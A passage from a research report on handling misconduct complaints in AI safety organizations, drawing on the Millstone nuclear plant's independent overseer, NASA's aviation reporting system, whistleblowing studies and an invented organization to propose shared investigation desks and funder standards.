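Because a company that writes its own tests can make them easy to pass, Little Harbor separately graded the company on 12 features of a strong safety culture and matched these to the four tests. The grades ran from red for a significant weakness to green for world class. A red or "yellow minus" meant the company was not ready. A panel of employees also had to agree.

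The fourth test used the company's count of problem areas, which fell from 33 in mid-1997 to nine by March 1998. But the company had stopped listing areas where it caught a problem early, and NRC staff warned that the count might no longer be useful.

In April 1998 Little Harbor judged all four results acceptable. The commissioners authorized one reactor, Unit 3, to restart that June, on condition that Little Harbor stay.

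### Was it the overseer?

Little Harbor arrived alongside other changes that could also have helped. The reactors were producing no electricity to sell, a new management team had taken over in late 1996, and the NRC had created a special office for Millstone. The company was also spending far more on handling concerns. No comparable plant went through the same changes without an overseer, so nobody can measure Little Harbor's separate effect.

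In 1995 the company had hired an outside evaluator who identified the problem correctly, but the company carried on as before. Outside advice was evidently not enough without someone who could keep the plant shut. It is harder to say whether the threat of a closed plant would have been enough without Little Harbor. The threat would certainly have made the company spend money. But the new programme had been running for about five months when Little Harbor found that the programme was not following its own manual, and a regulator that saw only the manual could have missed this.

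The NRC also depended heavily on Little Harbor's evidence. The consultants held structured interviews with 239 workers in the summer of 1997 and 298 in February 1998. NRC chair Shirley Jackson asked her staff whether they had done their own interviews. They said they had talked to some employees, but too few to draw statistical conclusions.

After Unit 3 restarted in July 1998, Little Harbor cut back to an advisory role, and the company continued to handle concerns faster. This suggests the company had learned to run the programme itself. But Unit 2 was still shut and also needed the commissioners' permission to restart, so the company remained under pressure.

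### Ending the oversight

In January 1999 NRC staff recommended closing the order, while acknowledging "some fragility" in the programmes. The company was about to cut the number of managers from about 126 to 58. The reorganization prompted nine concerns in December 1998, and more workers than before asked for confidentiality. Jackson thought this seemed inconsistent with surveys showing that people felt safe. A company vice-president replied that workers were moving from anonymous complaints to confidential ones, and that this showed trust in the system.

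John Markowicz of Connecticut's Nuclear Energy Advisory Council wanted to keep Little Harbor on call until the reorganization was over, Unit 2 was running and the NRC had answered its Inspector General. He feared that workers who distrusted the company might no longer trust the NRC either. His proposal would have cost little, and it would have ended the oversight only after events that could strain the new system.

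The commissioners voted to close the order. One of them, Jeffrey Merrifield, relied partly on the company's promise of continued outside audits (NRC (1999)). The 12-month ban on further work had to be dropped so that Little Harbor could do them. Little Harbor agreed on condition that the public and the NRC received its reports at the same time as the company. That made it difficult to hide a bad report, but the company could now choose not to renew the contract. This made the arrangement more like that of the embedded evaluators at AI companies, who also work by agreement.

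Unit 2 restarted in May 1999. At a follow-up meeting, apparently in 2000, the NRC said its staff had completed three inspections of the area since the previous July. The figures through 1998 show no relapse, but they stop before both the order and the need for permission to restart had ended.

The NRC had no overseer of its own, and Jackson said at the hearing that some might say it needed third-party oversight too. *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 1999) records that the commissioners told their staff to handle retaliation complaints faster. By then Millstone was closing its internal cases in about a month.

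### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

American aviation has a reporting system that works almost the opposite way. Pilots were reluctant to tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about their mistakes because it can fine them and suspend their licences. NASA, which cannot punish them, has collected the reports since 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew now submit roughly 100,000 reports a year.

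A person who files a report gives a name and phone number so that NASA's analysts can ask questions. The analysts then remove the name and other identifying details, return the part of the form that contains them, and add the account to a public database. If several reports describe the same confusing runway sign, NASA can alert those who can replace it.

The reporter also gets limited protection. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not normally impose a fine or suspension if the pilot reported within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the FAA has found no other violation by that pilot in the past five years. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence, and NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached.

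The system suits honest errors because the person reporting is often the person who made the mistake. The remedy is usually a better procedure or piece of equipment, so nobody needs to know which pilot misread the sign. An engineer at an AI company who accidentally left a test system connected to the internet could report it the same way, and other companies could learn from it.

A harassment accusation loses most of its value without names, because an investigator cannot question the accused, look for other complaints about him or protect his coworkers, and the accused cannot defend himself. A promise not to punish rule-breaking would also protect the wrong person. The complainant has usually broken no rule, and the promise would not stop a manager from writing her a bad reference.

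Millstone used separate channels for the two kinds of problem. Workers filed more than 10,000 reports a year about faulty equipment, procedures and mistakes, and the company tracked the repairs. The concerns programme handled a few hundred cases at most, many of which needed an investigator who knew the names and could keep them confidential.

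## What the cases share and where they differ

Millstone had no admired founder and no great cause to protect, yet its managers handled workers' complaints badly for years. The table compares it with the other cases. The ratings for dense ties, founder authority and mission urgency are rough judgements. Iwerne and L'Arche are rated "medium" for urgency because members thought the work was sacred but didn't think time was short.

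| Case | Misconduct | Ties / founder / urgency | First told | Time until action | What forced action | Cost to the reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton-Barratt | Interpersonal | High / low / medium | A caseworker who was his friend | About two years | TIME's article | None known |
| CEA and Riley | Interpersonal | High / low / medium | Five staff, who got Riley's document | 11 months to a finding | Lorenz's complaint, then her appeal | She resigned |
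| Leverage | Interpersonal | High / high / medium | Not known | Six months from post to inquiry report | A former member's post | Not known |
| Alameda | Institutional | High / high / medium | The founder and movement leaders | Over four years | The collapse of FTX | Jobs, and one visa |
| Nonlinear (disputed) | Interpersonal | High / high / high | CEA and others in the movement | Just over a year to the post | Pace's post | Published private details |
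| Harvard | Interpersonal | Medium / low / low | University officials | 35 years from the first finding to a full inquiry | Press articles | Karl left |
| Iwerne | Interpersonal | High / medium / medium | The head of the camps | A private ban within weeks, exposure after 35 years | A broadcast | No known reprisal, but little help |
| L'Arche | Interpersonal | High / high / medium | Clergy, later L'Arche's leaders | Over four years after leaders heard | A further testimony | Disbelief |
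| Uber | Interpersonal | Low / medium / low | HR | Just over a year | Fowler's post | A lost course place and a threat of dismissal |
| Theranos | Institutional | Medium / high / low | The founder and the president | 19 months | A letter to a regulator, and the press | Over $400,000 in one family's legal fees |
| OpenAI's exit terms | Institutional | Medium / medium / high | Not known | A week after the article | Vox's reporting | Equity at risk |
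| Millstone | Institutional | Low / low / low | Managers | Five years from the first study | A regulator that kept the plant shut | Demotions |

The table leaves out OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026 because nobody outside the company has established what happened.

### What public cases leave out

In seven of the 12 rows, an article, broadcast or post forced the action. But these cases, like the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied, come only from those that became public, so they don't show that only publicity works.

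Suppose two organizations each receive 100 complaints, and one handles 90 of them properly while the other handles only 10 properly. If a tenth of the mishandled complaints reach a journalist and none of the others do, the public sees one failure at the first organization, nine at the second, and no successes at either. Outsiders likewise learn about very few of the Community Health team's cases.

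Misconduct that nobody reports is missing too. A survey can partly fill this gap by including people who kept quiet. In 2010 a US government agency surveyed 42,020 federal employees, and 3,770 said they had seen illegal or wasteful activity in the past year. *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) groups these witnesses by whom they had told. About 47% had told someone who could act, such as a supervisor or inspector, and 35% had told nobody. Another 16% had told only friends, family, co-workers or an unspecified "other", and many of these people had probably taken part in something like a whisper network.

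About 60% of what the witnesses described was waste, so the survey is more useful for understanding institutional misconduct than harassment. It also cannot show how often reports led to fair outcomes.

### Dense ties move reports away from friends

Researchers have long disagreed about how close networks affect misconduct. *Cheaters hide and seek* (Shea et al., 2019) describes a large literature that links dense networks to ethical behaviour, because members can watch and punish one another. Those networks also support their members, and a wrongdoer may receive as much support as anyone else.

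*Whistleblowing and Group Affiliation* (Bergemann and Aven, 2023) helps explain how both effects can exist. It uses the same federal survey and covers 2,901 employees who knew of wrongdoing by another government employee. They had rated how far "a spirit of cooperation and teamwork" existed in their work unit. From the lowest rating to the highest, the chance of reporting someone inside the unit fell from 61% to 48%, while the chance of reporting someone outside it rose from 42% to 59%. Bergemann and Aven think that members of a friendly team protect one another, and also feel safer accusing an outsider because their teammates will back them.

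The first result could have arisen because reporting a teammate spoiled the mood of the team, and not the other way around. But the pattern held among people who had reported anonymously. It also appeared in an experiment in which 294 working adults each read one of four invented scenarios. The scenarios varied whether the team was friendly or hostile and whether the wrongdoer belonged to it.

About half of the wrongdoing in the survey involved someone in the witness's own unit. At that share, the two effects nearly cancel out, and overall reporting is 52% in the least friendly units and 53% in the friendliest. If 90% of the people a witness might report were insiders, as they could be where colleagues, housemates and grantmakers all know one another, the same rates would put reporting at 59% in the least friendly groups and 49% in the friendliest. This is only an illustration. Carnegie Mellon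 University noted in a summary that the study did not examine overlapping groups or separate harassment from wrongdoing that harmed only the organization.

Outside work, too, people say they are less likely to report a friend than a stranger. In *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013), 83 people rated how likely they would be to report seven offences, from stealing a dollar out of a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. On a seven-point scale, the average was 5.3 for a stranger, 4.5 for a close friend and 4.3 for a relative. In a second experiment, 142 people first wrote a short essay arguing that fairness matters more than loyalty, or the reverse. Those who had argued for fairness rated themselves more likely to report a friend (4.7 against 4.0), but the essays made no clear difference for strangers. A repeat with 151 people gave similar results.

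These were answers about hypothetical crimes, and people overestimate their own courage. Dungan and colleagues found a weaker effect in real decisions. Each extra point of concern about harming colleagues or the organization was associated with about 12% lower odds of having reported wrongdoing. This association became statistically marginal once they controlled for how costly and frequent the wrongdoing was. They used the same survey as Bergemann and Aven, so the two studies' results do not independently confirm each other.

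Loyalty can also be a reason to report misconduct. Van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that potential whistleblowers often have to choose between loyalties, and that reminding people of the wider group they belong to may make reporting easier. Someone at an AI safety organization could reasonably see reporting a colleague's faked result as an act of loyalty to the field.

A study of towns and parishes suggests that it also matters whether a network contains separate groups. In *The Publicization of Organizational Misconduct*, Piazza and Jourdan (2024) studied publicity about child abuse by Catholic clergy in the United States. They measured social connection by the density of places such as bowling alleys and community centres, according to HEC Paris' *How Community Structure and Social Connections Catalyze Corporate Scandals*, a summary based on an interview with Jourdan. Cases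 got more publicity in well-connected and ethnically mixed communities, and less where the Church was central to local life. People who met often could pass on a rumour, but it took someone with less to lose from the scandal to repeat it publicly.

By that reasoning, Berkeley's shared offices should spread warnings quickly, while common funders and a shared cause should discourage people from taking them further. In the Iwerne case, many people knew about Smyth, but their private warnings protected only places where they had friends, and not the boys in Zimbabwe. This gives some support to the fear that newcomers would miss a warning. But word does not always spread even among members, since most people at L'Arche did not know about the misconduct there.

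### What a person loses by leaving

Dense ties can also weaken people's outside options, and the best evidence on outside options is about jobs. Dahl and Knepper (2022), in *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, note that at least one in 28 American workers reports sexual harassment each year in anonymous surveys, but only one in 11,000 files a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). There is roughly one charge for every 390 people harassed, though much of the harassment may not meet the legal standard.

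Their model compares the gains from reporting with the cost of being fired for it. Let α be the harm from the harassment, p the chance that a report succeeds, and γ the compensation if it does. Let θ be the chance of a retaliatory dismissal, w the person's current pay and V the value of being out of that job, including the prospect of another. The person reports if:

pγ + (1 − θ)pα ≥ θ(w − α − V)

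Take someone whose pay is worth 100, with a 25% risk of dismissal, a 50% chance of success and no compensation. She reports harassment once the harm reaches 16 if V is 60, but not until it reaches 32 if V is 20.

Nobody can count unreported cases, so Dahl and Knepper looked at the cases people did file. If victims with poor alternatives to their current job report only the worst harassment, a larger share of their charges should have merit. They tested this with every sexual harassment charge filed with the EEOC between 2000 and 2016. A one-point rise in unemployment increased the probability that a charge had merit by only 0.5–0.7%. A benefit cut in North Carolina had a much larger effect. In 2013 the state reduced maximum weekly unemployment benefits from $535 to $350 and the maximum duration from 26 weeks to 20. The share of charges with merit then rose by seven percentage points, or over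 30%, relative to nearby southern states.

North Carolina's benefit cut is good evidence that outside options matter, because it came while the job market was recovering and did not make it harder for employers to defend themselves. Evidence from periods when jobs were scarce is harder to interpret, because harassment might also have become worse. The model implies some of this, since employers can get away with more when victims are less willing to report.

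The workers in these charges were disproportionately from hotels, restaurants and shops. AI safety researchers usually have better job prospects, so unemployment benefits would probably matter less to them. The risk of losing friends, a visa or a place in the field may matter more, but no comparable study has measured its effect.

The federal survey also only partly supports the emphasis on retaliation. Dungan and colleagues found that fear of reprisal predicted whether people said they would report misconduct in future, but not whether they had reported it. Federal employees have unusually secure jobs, which may be why. People who understood what the oversight bodies did were more likely to have reported, so any organization should at least tell new staff whom to contact.

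### Founders: admiration and control

The evidence on founders is stronger for control than for charisma. Khanna, Kim and Lu (2014), in *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Frauds*, studied companies where the chief executive had appointed many of the other executives and directors. Such companies were more likely to commit fraud, and the fraud was less likely to come to light. This could have been because dishonest executives choose friendly boards, but the result held for board changes unrelated to fraud, such as those caused by the deaths of executives and directors.

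Connections through old schools, jobs and clubs had mostly insignificant effects on detection. So, at least for fraud, owing the boss a position seems to matter more than having known the boss for years. Vanier's hand-picked advisory council at L'Arche fits this pattern. Of the usual safeguards, only an independent audit committee helped.

The evidence that a leader's charisma suppresses reports of misconduct is less direct. Cambridge Judge Business School's *The ‘awestruck effect’* (2015) describes an experiment in which several hundred people responded to scenarios about leaders. They held back their emotions more with charismatic leaders, which could make them less critical of what the leader said. But the experiment did not test whether they would report misconduct.

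Managers can also encourage people to speak. Detert and Burris (2007), in *Leadership behavior and employee voice*, studied 3,149 employees and 223 managers in a restaurant chain. Employees' suggestions for improvement were more consistently related to a manager's openness than to an inspiring style of leadership. Suggesting an improvement is much safer than accusing the owner of misconduct, though. In the interviews for *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, employees named leaders two to five levels above them as a reason to stay quiet nearly as often as they named their immediate boss. In a 50-person organization, the founder is seldom more than two or three levels away.

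None of the cases allows a direct comparison between complaints about a founder and complaints about ordinary staff at the same organization. But CEA's handling of Riley shows that an organization can fail badly when the complaint is about an ordinary employee.

### Urgency can work in both directions

Kim, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding contemporary forms of exploitation*, tested a related idea in seven studies and a meta-analysis. People found it more acceptable to treat workers badly, for instance by giving them unpaid weekend work or demeaning tasks outside their job, if they thought the workers were passionate about the work. A manager could easily think the same way about a researcher who wants to prevent human extinction. However, the studies tested the effect of passion, not urgency, and unpaid weekend work is much less serious than harassment. The studies also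 did not measure whether people reported mistreatment.

The federal survey gives some support to the more hopeful half of the hypothesis, that people who care about a mission will report institutional misconduct. Dungan and colleagues scored employees on statements such as "Making a difference in society means more to me than personal achievements." Each extra point on this scale multiplied the odds of having reported by 1.32, the largest effect of any factor they tested. This evidence is also indirect, because someone can want to help society without believing that time is short.

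The clearest evidence that a cause influenced how people handled misconduct is what they said at the time. Ruston worried about the effect on evangelism in 1982, and CFAR's committee mentioned an accused man's usefulness to its goals. But Uber protected "high performers" without any comparable cause, so a manager who values someone's output for commercial reasons may do the same damage.

### Which condition has the strongest support

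Dense ties are the best-supported explanation for why communities suppress misconduct, particularly where those ties make people protect an insider or leave a complainant with nowhere else to go. The supporting studies include experiments and research on real decisions, and several cases fit their findings. A founder's control of appointments has the next strongest support, followed by urgency. There is too little evidence about charisma alone to rank it.

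These conditions are hard to separate using these cases. Leverage, Alameda, Nonlinear and L'Arche all had both strong founders and dense ties, because founders hire people who share the mission, and those people become friends through the work. Harvard, Uber and Millstone show that none of the three conditions is necessary for a complaint to fail. In all three cases, acting on the complaint would have caused trouble for someone whose cooperation or output the people in charge valued, or made more work for managers already tired of complaints.

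### Three complaints at one organization

Lantern is an invented AI safety organization with 50 staff. Its founder, Ines, recruited three of the five directors, and one foundation supplies 70% of the budget. Three employees have complaints:

- Nadia says another engineer keeps sending her sexual messages after she asked him to stop.
- Tom says Ines told him to leave failed runs out of a safety report.
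- Priya says the grantmaker handling Lantern's renewal propositioned her and hinted that her answer would affect the grant.

The table shows how each route would work for them and who has a conflict of interest.

| Route | Nadia, about a peer | Tom, about the founder | Priya, about the grantmaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal desk | HR can read the messages and discipline him. Conflicted if the HR manager is his friend | Conflicted, because the HR manager works for Ines | Conflicted, because Lantern needs the grant. HR has no power over him |
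| Community desk | Can bar him from its events. The caseworker may know either of them | Can warn others but cannot demand the test files | Conflicted if the foundation funds the desk |
| Outside investigator | Few conflicts if the contract protects the investigator's findings | Three of the five directors doing the hiring owe Ines their seats | Lantern can hire one, but only the foundation can make him answer |
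| Regulator | No personal conflict, but slow and hard to keep anonymous | No personal conflict, but perhaps no law to enforce | No personal conflict, but a charge would normally concern Lantern's failure to protect her |
| Public post | Exposes her, and the writer may know him | Persuasive if he has the files, but he may break confidentiality | The writer may depend on the same foundation |
| Escrow | Leaves her waiting for a second complaint | Little use, since the files could settle it now | Useful if he has done this to other grantees |
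| Overseer | Can check that HR read the messages | Can read the files, but is conflicted if Ines can end the contract | Cannot question him unless the foundation has agreed |

Nadia should usually start with HR. If the HR manager is a friend of the engineer, a director or an outside investigator can take the case. Going to the EEOC first would be a hard way to stop the messages. According to Dahl and Knepper, the agency tells the employer within ten days of receiving a charge, and its inquiry then takes about ten months on average. Lantern is large enough for the EEOC to take her case, but she normally has 180 days from the offence to file, or longer in many states, so she should not wait indefinitely for HR to finish.

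Tom needs to get past both Ines and the HR manager, and probably the chair of the board. The two directors whom Ines did not recruit are his best chance, but the other three can outvote them. Lantern could solve this in advance by letting any two directors hire an investigator and setting aside money to pay for it. The investigator should receive the original test logs directly, because Ines's staff would otherwise choose what to show. California's SB 53 is unlikely to help Tom, since Lantern doesn't train the very large models it covers.

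Priya is in the most difficult position. If she tells Ines or Lantern's directors, they have to choose between an employee and most of the budget. The foundation can discipline its grantmaker, but the person who receives her complaint may be his friend, or may have approved grants on his recommendation. Someone else should take over the renewal before anyone questions him. But if the foundation reassigned grants only after complaints, he would know from the change that somebody at Lantern had complained. Rotating grantmakers routinely would make a complaint less obvious, but it would also take grants away from people who know the grantee's work well.

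### A shared outside intake desk

Ten organizations of Lantern's size could share an intake desk that none of them runs. Suppose it employed two investigators at $200,000 a year each, including overheads. Spread over the ten organizations' 500 staff, that would cost $800 per employee per year. If 2% of staff complained each year, the desk would get ten cases and could spend about 400 hours on each, more than Pace spent on Nonlinear. These figures are invented, but they suggest that ten organizations together could manage a cost that would be difficult for one alone.

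To provide third-party oversight, the desk would need powers that most advisers lack. Each organization should agree beforehand to preserve records and make staff available, and to pay a year ahead so that no director can cut off funding for an awkward investigation. The desk should send any findings about a founder to the founder and the independent directors at the same time. If an organization rejects a recommendation, it should have to explain why in writing.

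Sharing would also let the desk notice when complaints about one person came from several organizations. But a record of those complaints could become an unofficial blacklist, so the desk should tell people what they are accused of before it warns an employer about them, except where that would endanger someone, and it should delete weak allegations after a fixed period. The investigators would soon know many people in the field, and the most experienced candidates for the job may know them already, so people also need a second desk to go to when the first has a conflict of interest.

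### Standards set by funders

Lorenz and her two colleagues plan to propose standards that cover conflicts of interest in complaints, support for people who report, and conduct at events and coworking spaces. A funder could make some of these a condition of its grants. Nobody funds their project, so they can criticize foundations without losing a grant.

A sensible minimum would be short:

- Staff can take a complaint about the director to someone the director cannot dismiss.
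- An outsider investigates serious complaints about founders and directors.
- No employment or exit agreement stops anyone from reporting misconduct.
- The organization tells staff all this when they join.

Funders should pay for it. An organization with five staff cannot spend weeks writing policies, and a standard designed for 50 would mostly create paperwork. Small grantees could join a shared desk instead. Dobbin and Kalev's results also suggest that a formal procedure may do little good, so funders should ask whether staff know about the arrangement and trust it, as well as whether the document exists.

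How a funder responds to bad news matters even more. If it cuts off any grantee that upholds a complaint, grantees will have a strong reason not to uphold complaints, and the complainant could lose her job along with everyone else. A funder would do better to penalize concealment and retaliation, and to promise to keep paying staff for, say, six months if it has to close an organization down.

Funders could also improve outside options by offering a few months' pay to people who leave a grantee. In the earlier example, raising V from 20 to 40 lowers the level of harm at which the person reports from 32 to 24. Paying only those who complain would invite doubts about their motives, like those that followed Pace's payments. A fund open to anyone leaving would avoid this, though it would cost more and pay some people who did not need it.

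This would give more power to funders that already have a great deal. A minimum standard from Coefficient Giving alone would almost be a rule for the whole field, and a grantmaker who dislikes an organization could use a minor breach as an excuse to drop it. Funders should therefore be told whether a grantee met the standard, but not the names or details of complaints, and a grantee should be able to appeal to someone outside the foundation.

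The funders' own staff should be held to the same standards. Priya needs an investigator whom the foundation must answer but cannot fire. A foundation that pays for most of a shared desk could still threaten to stop paying, so several funders could put a few years' funding into a separate trust with trustees from outside the field. They would have to do this before they knew whose employee would face the first complaint.
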